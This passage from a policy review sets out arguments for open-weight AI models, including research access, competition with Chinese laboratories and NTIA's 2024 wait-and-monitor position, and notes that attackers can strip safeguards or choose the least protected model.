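A third group holds that the benefits of openness outweigh the risk from safeguards that owners can remove. According to NTIA, open models let less wealthy groups take part in research, reduce the power of a few large companies, and allow people to use AI without sending their data to anyone. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Özcan and colleagues support openness under the right conditions but admit that few studies have measured its economic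 value. They infer that value from related work, including an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2 percent of national income in the long run.

Supporters of openness also argue that restrictions would mostly help China. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open models and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) calls for the United States to make safer open models a national priority. If developers will use open models anyway, it is better that they start with ones whose makers tested them carefully. That helps with honest users, but an attacker can choose the least protected model of the same ability.

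Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous open models are now and how soon that will change. In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That position was reasonable when open models were weaker. Its main drawback, which NTIA recognised, is that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had developed or released a model that posed it.
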